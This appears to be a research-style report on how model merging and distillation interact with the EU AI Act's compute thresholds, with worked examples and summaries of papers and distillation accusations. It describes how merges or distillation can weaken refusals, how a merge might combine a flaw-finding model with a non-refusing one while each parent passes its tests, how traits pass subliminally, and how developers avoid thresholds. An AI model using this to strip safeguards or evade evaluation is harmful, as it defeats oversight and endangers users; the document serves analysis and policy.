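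The one-third rule is only in the guidelines, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendment neither suspended nor delayed the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The amendment mainly gives more time to makers of high-risk AI systems, which are products in sensitive fields rather than the models inside them.

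B may find those rules more relevant than the one-third rule. Software that advises on treatment can count as a medical device, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists medical devices among the products to which the Act's full high-risk rules apply, now from August 2028. The amendment also clarifies that when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system and becomes its new provider, the original provider must hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known failures, and give the new provider technical access for testing. B could use that help but probably can't demand it from A, because A released a general-purpose model and never provided a high-risk system.

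## Merged models and rules that count training compute

A regulator can count the compute B used for fine-tuning, even if the amount is tiny. Developer C merges B's clinic model with another fine-tuned version of A's model and does no training. The merged model may still behave differently from both of the models it combines, so C's case is a good test of any rule that measures a modification by its training compute.

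### How merging works

In this example, the other version is a legal model, and each model has only three weights. The real models have 70 billion each, but the arithmetic for each weight is the same.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B's clinic model | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Legal model | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Clinic task vector | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
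| Legal task vector | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Merge by plain average | 1.35 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Merge by adding both task vectors | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Merge by TIES | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The plain average takes half of each parent, but C could instead use 70% of one and 30% of the other. Averaging dilutes what the parents learned. For example, legal training raised the second weight by 0.5, but the merged model keeps only 0.2 of that increase.

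A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning made, or the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. C can add both vectors to A's model, scaled by a number $\lambda$:

$$\text{merged} = \text{A's model} + \lambda \, (\tau_{\text{clinic}} + \tau_{\text{legal}})$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this is the plain average again. With $\lambda = 1$, the merge adds both sets of changes in full, but they still partly cancel on the third weight, because the parents changed it in opposite directions.

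Several methods try to reduce such conflicts. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) summarises one of them, TIES, which first trims the small changes and then resolves conflicts in sign. In the example, TIES drops the −0.1 and the +0.1. On the third weight, +0.4 outweighs −0.2, so it drops the −0.2 as well. It then averages the remaining changes for each weight, which leaves the largest changes at full size.

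DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Deleting half and doubling the others might turn the clinic vector into (+1.2, 0, +0.8). The resulting errors would ruin a model with three weights, but they largely cancel out over billions. Two vectors thinned this way both change a given weight only a quarter of the time.

C also has to choose the shares, the scaling and the method, possibly with different settings for each layer. A program can search for a good recipe by trying many, scoring each merged model on a test, and varying the best recipes. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) report that merged models have reached the top of competitive leaderboards, and that some can do more than any of the fine-tuned models that went into them.

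### Why the parents need a common ancestor

The units inside a neural network have no natural order. For example, two tiny networks might both calculate $3x + 5y$ from two positive inputs. In the first network, unit 1 reads $x$ and multiplies it by 3, and unit 2 reads $y$ and multiplies it by 5. The second network has the same two units in the opposite order. If someone averages the two networks weight by weight, each unit in the merged network reads half of $x$ and half of $y$ and multiplies the sum by 4, so the network calculates $4x + 4y$ instead of $3x + 5y$.

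Two models trained separately from scratch will almost certainly have their units in different orders. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and moves them only slightly, so each unit mostly keeps its old job, and averaging then combines like with like. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parents' weights, then

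$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the worst case. The bound concerns average error on whatever data defines the loss, so a merged model could satisfy it and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

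### What merging does to refusals

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) reports that one unsafe parent can make the merged model unsafe. Merging copies whatever fine-tuning changed, which may include weakened refusals. So C can't rely on A's careful safety training if the legal model's maker undid it.

Merges of safe parents look better. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merges of safety-trained models and found that the merges complied with almost no harmful requests. *AlignMerge* (2025) did find a small set of failures in ordinary merges. These were often borderline answers that would pass a toxicity filter but had drifted from the safest parent's behaviour. C could miss these failures if it only counts refusals.

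People also merge an assistant model with the pre-trained model it came from, for example to better match its confidence to its accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested the full range of mixtures with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the share of the pre-trained model rose, and levelled off around that model's own score of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

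The study argues from this that such a merge is always at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. The results don't support so strong a claim. A pre-trained model is often poor at following instructions, and a merge that follows them well but refuses half as often as the assistant might be more useful to an attacker than either parent. The argument also doesn't apply if the developer published only the assistant.

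Merging can repair safeguards too. *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!* (2024) calculated a "safety vector" and added it to fine-tuned models to bring back their refusals. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to medical and financial models built on Llama-3-8B. They added to the pre-trained Llama weights both the changes that had produced a medical model and the changes that had produced Meta's own assistant.

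On 3,021 risky prompts, the merged medical model gave safe answers 99.67% of the time. Training the medical model directly to prefer safe answers achieved 81.46% with an adapter and 89.55% with full fine-tuning. The merged model also scored highest of the three on medicine, at 61.33 against 59.75 and 58.58. B could make this repair with little compute if A had published its pre-trained model as well as the assistant.

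Models still need testing afterwards because the method isn't fully reliable. With Qwen-2.5 models, the same recipe made a coding model safer with little loss of performance, but it made a mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be very sensitive to changes in the weights. They tried only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and left medical safety tests for later. The 99.67% figure therefore doesn't show whether a model would avoid giving a wrong dose for a child.

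*SafeMERGE* (2025) changes less of the model by merging only the fine-tuned layers that deviate from a safe direction, as measured by the angle between them. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on school mathematics, 29 layers of the adapter needed merging. The merged model scored 78.5%, higher than before the repair, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original assistant. A clinic would also have to check that its chatbot doesn't refuse harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about overdoses. The *Safety Patching* study found that existing merging methods, used directly, didn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

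### What the one-third rule counts

Merging two models by weighted average takes two multiplications and one addition for each weight, or about 2.1 × 10^11 operations for 70 billion weights. The merged model uses more than that to process two tokens. A third of A's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, ten trillion times the compute used for the merge.

An automated search takes more compute, but far too little to reach the threshold. Trying 1,000 recipes on 500 questions, at 300 tokens per answer, would take about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 100,000 of the threshold.

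The Commission's guidelines list merging among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they don't mention it in the passage on modifiers. This difficulty doesn't matter when a developer merges versions of its own model, because they all count as one model. When someone else merges them, the one-third rule depends on the training compute "used for the modification", and it isn't obvious what that includes.

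The table compares three readings. The first results column covers C, assuming that the legal model's maker also trained on a billion tokens. The second covers a merge of two versions of A's model that different companies have each trained further with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Percentages are shares of A's original compute.

| What counts as the modification | C's merge | Merge of two heavily trained versions |
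|---|---|---|
| Only the merging arithmetic | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| The arithmetic and the parents' fine-tuning | 0.013% | 57% |
| All the training behind the parents | Just over 100% | 157% |

The narrowest reading fits the words best. C used almost no compute, and other people used the rest earlier for their own purposes. On this reading, no merge of existing models could meet the criterion, however much it changed the result.

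Counting the parents' fine-tuning describes a merge more accurately, because C's model contains the results of that work. C would still be far below the threshold, and would need about 5,000 parents like B's to reach it. The person who merged the two heavily trained versions would be well over it, although neither company that paid for the training was. That person would need to know how much compute each company had used, which neither has to disclose.

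Counting all the compute used to train the original models would make almost anyone who merges models commercially a provider, including someone who only wanted to repair a model's refusals. This approach sounds absurd but has some support in the European Commission's cumulative count, which applies to models with systemic risk and includes the training behind merged weights. If Inkling is a model with systemic risk, someone who merged two fine-tuned versions of it could, on a literal reading, have "used" about 10^25 FLOP and taken on the full set of safety duties, even though the merge took only a few minutes. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, since it expects few modifiers to become providers at present.

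The cumulative count could also include the same training twice, because both parents of C's merged model contain A's pre-training. If C counts that training once, the merged model's total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If C adds the full compute of both parents, the total is 12.6 × 10^24, and the Act would presume a systemic risk that neither parent has. Counting the shared training once is surely right, since A ran it only once, but the July 2025 guidelines don't state this explicitly.

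Even so, a merge can put a model above the compute threshold. If three versions of A's model each had a further 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of separate training, merging them would produce a model with a cumulative 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. On the narrow reading, the person who merged them isn't the provider, and none of the companies that trained the parent models made the merged model.

### Who would notice a significant change

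Legally, the Commission's test of significant change still seems to apply to a merged model, however little compute the merge took. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, read the guidelines the same way in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They report that people pointed out the compute threshold's limitations during the consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged them.

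But somebody has to apply the test, and C is the first candidate. Endal and colleagues describe two approaches for companies. A cautious company treats every adaptation as if it might make the company a provider, and documents it. A pragmatic company does this only for adaptations that meet the compute threshold or have clearly altered the model's behaviour or risk. The cautious approach takes C very little work, since a merge recipe fits on one page. The pragmatic approach is harder to defend, because C would have to test the merged model before it could say that the behaviour hasn't clearly changed.

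If C doesn't look, others might. A company that builds a product on C's model can complain to the AI Office, but it has to give reasons and first argue that C is a provider, since complaints can only be made against providers. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may carry systemic risk. Both routes, like the AI Office's own tests, depend on someone already suspecting a particular model among the thousands of merges online. A large training run leaves traces such as chip rentals and electricity bills, but Thakkar and colleagues point out that merging can run on an ordinary processor. C's description on a model hub may be the only record that a merge took place.

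If the Commission established that C is a provider, that would also change very little for a model like C's. C added no training data, so its copyright policy and data summary would have nothing to cover. C would still have to document the merge unless the open-source exemption applied.

The gap is therefore more serious for models with systemic risk, where provider status brings a duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. For example, one fine-tuned version of a powerful open model might be unusually good at finding software flaws but refuse to attack anything, while another no longer refuses harmful requests but is otherwise ordinary. A merge might combine the skill of the first with the compliance of the second, and the makers of both parent models could truthfully report that their own models had passed their tests. The published experiments don't show how often this would work,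 and merges often disappoint, as with the mathematics model that got worse at everything.

### Other ways round a compute threshold

Developers can often make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute, and merging is an extreme case of this wider problem. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four such techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They were concerned with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was set under an executive order that has since been revoked.

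| Technique | Effect on training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An extra 15% or so brings a detectable gain in ability | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Saves up to about 10 times | Lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP, or cover every student whose teacher is over the threshold |
| Model expansion | Saves 20% to 76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
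| More computing per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more saves about 100 times | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% comes from published measurements of how a model's error falls as training compute grows. Error varied by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a fall of 2%. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2% fall requires compute to grow by a factor of $0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$, or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

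Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% figure for the American threshold, where it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. If the EU used 15% instead of a third to decide who is a provider, all three companies in the earlier chain would qualify, with shares of 29%, 22% and 18%. So would the company that added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 9 × 10^24. B, at 0.007%, would still not be a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos would also add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, which the Commission doesn't do across companies. But 15% is where general ability detectably improves, which has little to do with when a model stops refusing requests. They acknowledge exceptions even for ability, citing a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

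The evidence for a tenfold saving from distillation is weaker. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it partly from students that are about a tenth the size of their teachers, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. In the direct comparison they show, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They found better support for a tenfold saving in two related reinforcement learning methods, in which a new model learns from an older model's demonstrations or builds on the older model's training.

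Their other remedy for distillation would cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. It would stop a company from training a huge model in secret and selling only its small student. But it would also put Developer D, with its small model and batch of purchased answers, under the same safety duties as the company that built the teacher. The Commission later chose instead to leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's count, so distilled models are treated differently from merged models, whose count includes their parents' compute.

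Model expansion builds a larger network around the weights of a smaller one, so part of the new model is already trained. A developer could have tried to count only the later training, but the Commission's cumulative count now rules this out for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. However, the count does not adjust for the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total could match an ordinary one trained with 10^25 and stay outside the strictest class.

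The last technique is the most awkward for regulators because it happens after training. A model can write many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before replying. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. They propose converting the extra effort into training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the normal cost at about 10^11 FLOP per token. A developer who spent a thousand times more would get the benefit of about a hundred times more training, so the model would count as 10^26 and fall under the EU threshold's presumption. (Their own example has an increase from 10^11 to 10^15, which they call three factors of ten, though it is four.)

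They expect the cost of each answer to discourage developers from using this to get around the rule, but admit that the rule would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding, where even larger savings are possible. Open weights add to the difficulty because the user decides how long the model runs. The developer can't know at release whether someone will use ten times the normal amount of compute on a question or ten thousand times.

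Merging isn't among the four techniques, and it would be hard to add. Each of these remedies needs a rate for converting a technique into an equivalent amount of ordinary training, such as ten times for distillation or 15% for fine-tuning. Merging has no stable rate, because the same few minutes of arithmetic made one Qwen model safer and ruined another.

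## What a model learns from another model's outputs

C's merged model contains weights that A and B could test, but developer D's model has none of the closed model's weights. Anything it learned from the closed model came through the outputs D bought. How much it could learn from them depends partly on what the closed model's developer lets customers see.

### Matching, copying and grading

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The original form of distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher is given "take the tablet with" and assigns 95% to "water", 4% to "food" and 1% to "milk". It would almost always write "water", but the probabilities also show that "food" is more likely than "milk".

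The difference between 4% and 1% is too small to affect training much, so *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) softens the probabilities first. If the network gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the softened probability is

$$q_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it to 3 turns 95%, 4% and 1% into 64%, 22% and 14%, a worked example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

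$$\mathcal{L} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T) \;-\; w \log q_c(1)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's, $c$ is the correct option, and $w$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part trains the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities, and the second trains it to favour the correct option at normal temperature. Softening weakens the training signal, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

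D usually can't use this method. Developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives these as the reasons most developers who distil reasoning train on written text instead. They collect the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, discard any they can show are wrong, and fine-tune the student to reproduce the rest.

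D can also use the teacher as a grader for reinforcement learning, so that the student learns from scores on its own answers. Hong, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters, as the student. For each problem, the student wrote eight answers and the teacher wrote four. The teacher compared the two sets and wrote 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as "the argument is logically coherent". It then checked each student answer against every criterion, with the answer's source hidden. An answer's score was the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. In one example, a partly correct proof scored 17/22, or 0.77, and an invented one scored 5/22, or 0.23.

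The student's score on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 24% to 65%, or to 62.5% when the teacher gave only a single overall mark. The student had its reasoning mode switched off, so part of the gain may be ability it already had with the mode on.

Hong and colleagues also compared the methods using one open-weight teacher. The student reached 27% after training on written answers, 48% after matching probabilities, and 63% after grading. If this result holds more widely, withholding probabilities does little to stop distillation.

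| Method | What the student's developer needs | Can a buyer of closed access use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities and compatible tokens | Usually not |
| Training on written answers | Text | Yes |
| Training on full reasoning | The teacher's reasoning as text | Only if the teacher's developer shows it |
| Grading the student's answers | Text, throughout training | Yes |

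The last column covers only what works technically. A contract may still forbid it.

### From copying style to copying skill

In 2023, training a model on another model's outputs looked like a poor way to improve its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and followed instructions better, but they fell short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these gaps. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model.

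Since then, open base models have become much stronger, and teacher models have begun to produce long chains of reasoning that a student can imitate. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. The Qwen student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that model scored 47%.

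The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. This student started from a model already specialised in mathematics and is too small to store much scientific knowledge, so it can look very strong or quite weak depending on the test.

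In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how few examples fine-tuning would need. They gave about 59,000 questions to a Google Gemini model that showed its reasoning, then removed faulty records and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 covering 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

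The student model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. It solved two more when the researchers made it keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The teacher scored 60%. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, so the student probably learned a way of working more than a set of facts. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the full set of 59,000 worked much worse, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Someone repeating this would therefore have to buy far more than 1,000 answers to select from, but a small firm could still afford them.

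### Agent skills from a teacher that hides its reasoning

Developers have responded by hiding the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, returns it in encrypted form with at most a summary. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested whether hiding the reasoning prevents distillation. The teacher was the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna, working as an agent that took many actions in a row to finish a task. It operated everyday apps for a user in AppWorld and fixed problems in real software in SWE-bench Verified.

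The researchers trained the students on Luna's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. One version added the short summaries that OpenAI provides. To limit other changes, they added some of each student's earlier writing to the training data and penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour. For the tests, they switched the students' own reasoning back on.

| Student and test | Before | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Teacher |
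|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7% | 18.0% | 27.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 5.8% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 88.2% |

With summaries, the small student closed half of the gap to its teacher on AppWorld and 29% of it on SWE-bench Verified. The AppWorld training used only 270 teacher runs, three on each of 90 tasks. The software training used 2,970 successful runs, and its results are less certain because they come from one training run per student.

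D could also fill in the missing reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used another model to write plausible reasoning for Luna's final answers. A student model trained on the answers with this reasoning beat one trained on the answers alone by 8.9 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and by 6.4 points on the harder MATH-500.

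Work with open teachers shows what students can learn from more data. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected over 200,000 records of two open models working on software, and students trained on those records solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified. In *MindForge* (2026), a student with 27 billion parameters learned to rebuild programs without seeing their source code, and its score rose from 38% to 50%. It also improved at tasks outside its training, such as translating software from one programming language to another.

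Standard tests may not show that a student has changed. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with summaries from an open teacher, its AppWorld score rose from 7% to 35%, while its scores for mathematics, instruction-following and general knowledge each changed by at most 1.5 points.

### Whether refusals carry over

Some of a closed model's safeguards are outside its weights, and a student can't inherit those. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of 1,120 questions without the company's external risk-control system and 8.5% with it. When DeepSeek added wording designed to get round refusals, the figures were 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists results in mathematics, science and programming, but not safety, for the six students trained on R1's answers. This is common. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model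 Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation focus on whether the student kept the teacher's skills and don't assess its safety.

A student can learn a teacher's refusals, but only from examples. D is paying for useful answers and has little reason to keep refusals, so its training data may contain none. If D started from an open-weight assistant, the student already has refusals of its own, and distillation can weaken them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, across several model families, students that learned harmless tasks from a teacher got better at the tasks but also complied with more harmful requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments used only adapters and automatic judges, but B has to check for the same side effect.

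Some developers distil safety on purpose, by training a student on a teacher's reasoning about which requests to refuse, but the effects of the choice of teacher are hard to predict. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger and more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students. One student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general usefulness after training with a very small teacher.

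Other behaviour shifts too, sometimes for the better. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary assistants. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the assistants. They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the assistants. But they were much better at protecting private information. Under one kind of attack, they leaked it in 50% of cases, while the assistants leaked it in 97%.

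These results give some support to Anthropic's argument that student models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But the changes vary too much to assume that a particular student has lost them.

### Traits hidden in the data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

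1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

A developer would want to know whether a harmful trait could spread the same way as a fondness for cats. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in an open Qwen model.

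The usual explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by moving it a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta$, so that its weights are $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$. Training on the numbers then moves the student by $\delta$. Following the derivation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the squared distance between student and teacher changes by

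$$\lVert \theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta.$$

The student gets closer to the teacher if its step is small enough and points partly in the teacher's direction. Suppose the teacher and student each have two weights and start at (1, 2), and the teacher has moved to (1.1, 2). If training on the teacher's outputs moves the student to (1.02, 2.03), the squared distance between them falls from 0.0100 to 0.0073. The student has made a fifth of the teacher's change in the first weight, although its training data never mentioned the teacher's trait.

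Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. The proof doesn't apply to a student with a different base, for much the same reason that merging unrelated models fails.

In most experiments, a shared base model matters for transfer from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a teacher from the OLMo family and a student from the Qwen family and found no transfer. The student named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data.

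In their tests with Pythia, a family of small open models, a comparison group of students learned from teachers that didn't have the preference. Among students with the same base as a teacher that did have it, 97% ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order differed, 19% of students exceeded the whole comparison group, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though the largest was 61. A shared base therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary for it. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

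Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of adapters, because it disappeared with full fine-tuning in their tests. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, not far above the original 9%. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

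Filtering may not help. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only the frequencies in the teacher's lists, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. Testing for the teacher's exact trait could also miss the problem, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a different but related preference.

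D probably faces less risk from this than B. The owner of a closed model doesn't normally publish its base model, so D's student is unlikely to have the same base as its teacher, unless the closed model was built on an open-weight model that D also uses. But B might well use A's assistant or another version of A's model to write its practice dialogues, and then teacher and student would have the same base.

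A student can learn traits that are visible in the text even if it doesn't share a base model with its teacher. If the closed model recommends a bad programming habit in its answers, D's student can learn it, and *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that its students have probably inherited their teachers' biases and systematic errors. Ordinary prose may also carry less obvious preferences. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which such preferences passed between model families even after the researchers had filtered the text.

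### Who can assess D's model

The closed model's developer may have tested it thoroughly, but those results don't describe D's student. They may overstate the student's danger, because a student usually has only part of its teacher's skill, or understate it, because the student may lack the teacher's refusals and filters. An attacker might find a model that solves 28% of software tasks and never refuses more useful than one that solves 88% and refuses to help. The student's size is also a poor guide to its ability, as DeepSeek's smallest model showed in mathematics.

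The teacher's developer may not know that the student exists. It can see D's requests, but not what D does with the answers. The 270 runs behind the AppWorld students are few enough to look like normal use. Even if the developer suspects distillation, it can't test the student unless D publishes the model or sells access to it.

So only D can test the student before release. If D started from an open-weight model, it can use B's approach and ask both that model and the student the same harmful and innocent questions. If D trained the student from scratch, it has no earlier version to compare. It could question the teacher instead, but the teacher's filters would affect the replies, so a difference in refusals wouldn't show how much of the teacher's behaviour the student had failed to learn.

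D also needs to test its model on the skill it set out to copy and on related skills. A student that has learned to repair software may also have become better at finding security flaws, which tests of mathematics and general knowledge might not reveal. D should read a sample of the answers it bought, for the same reason B should read its clinic dialogues. It would also help to record which version of the teacher wrote them, when, and under what instructions. If the teacher's developer later announces a flaw in that version, D's customers will want to know whether their model learned from it, and D may be the only one who can tell them.

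## Judging claims that firms copied frontier models by distillation

Developer D bought a batch of answers from a closed model and told nobody. American AI companies and US government agencies say that large Chinese developers have done the same on an industrial scale, often through fraudulent accounts. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for most new derivatives. If the accusations are right, thousands of modifiers are unknowingly building on models that partly derive from Claude or GPT.

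To make the whole case, an accuser has to show that the company sent the requests, that it trained on the answers, that this training added much to its model's abilities, and that the model lacks safeguards as a result. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other three.

### The accusations since January 2025

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts that in January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, a few weeks after DeepSeek had attracted attention with a model that was unusually cheap to develop. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke about it publicly the same month.

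On 12 February 2026 OpenAI took the complaint to a House of Representatives committee on competition with China in a letter. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes its accusation that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting a model's reasoning and now combined it with synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on judgements of which answers are better. Wildeford adds that Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month.

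Anthropic followed on 23 February, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. In June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks.

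By 10 September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. The later counts in this table come from two press accounts of that publication, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report |
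|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, March to April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The US government made its own accusation two days earlier, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

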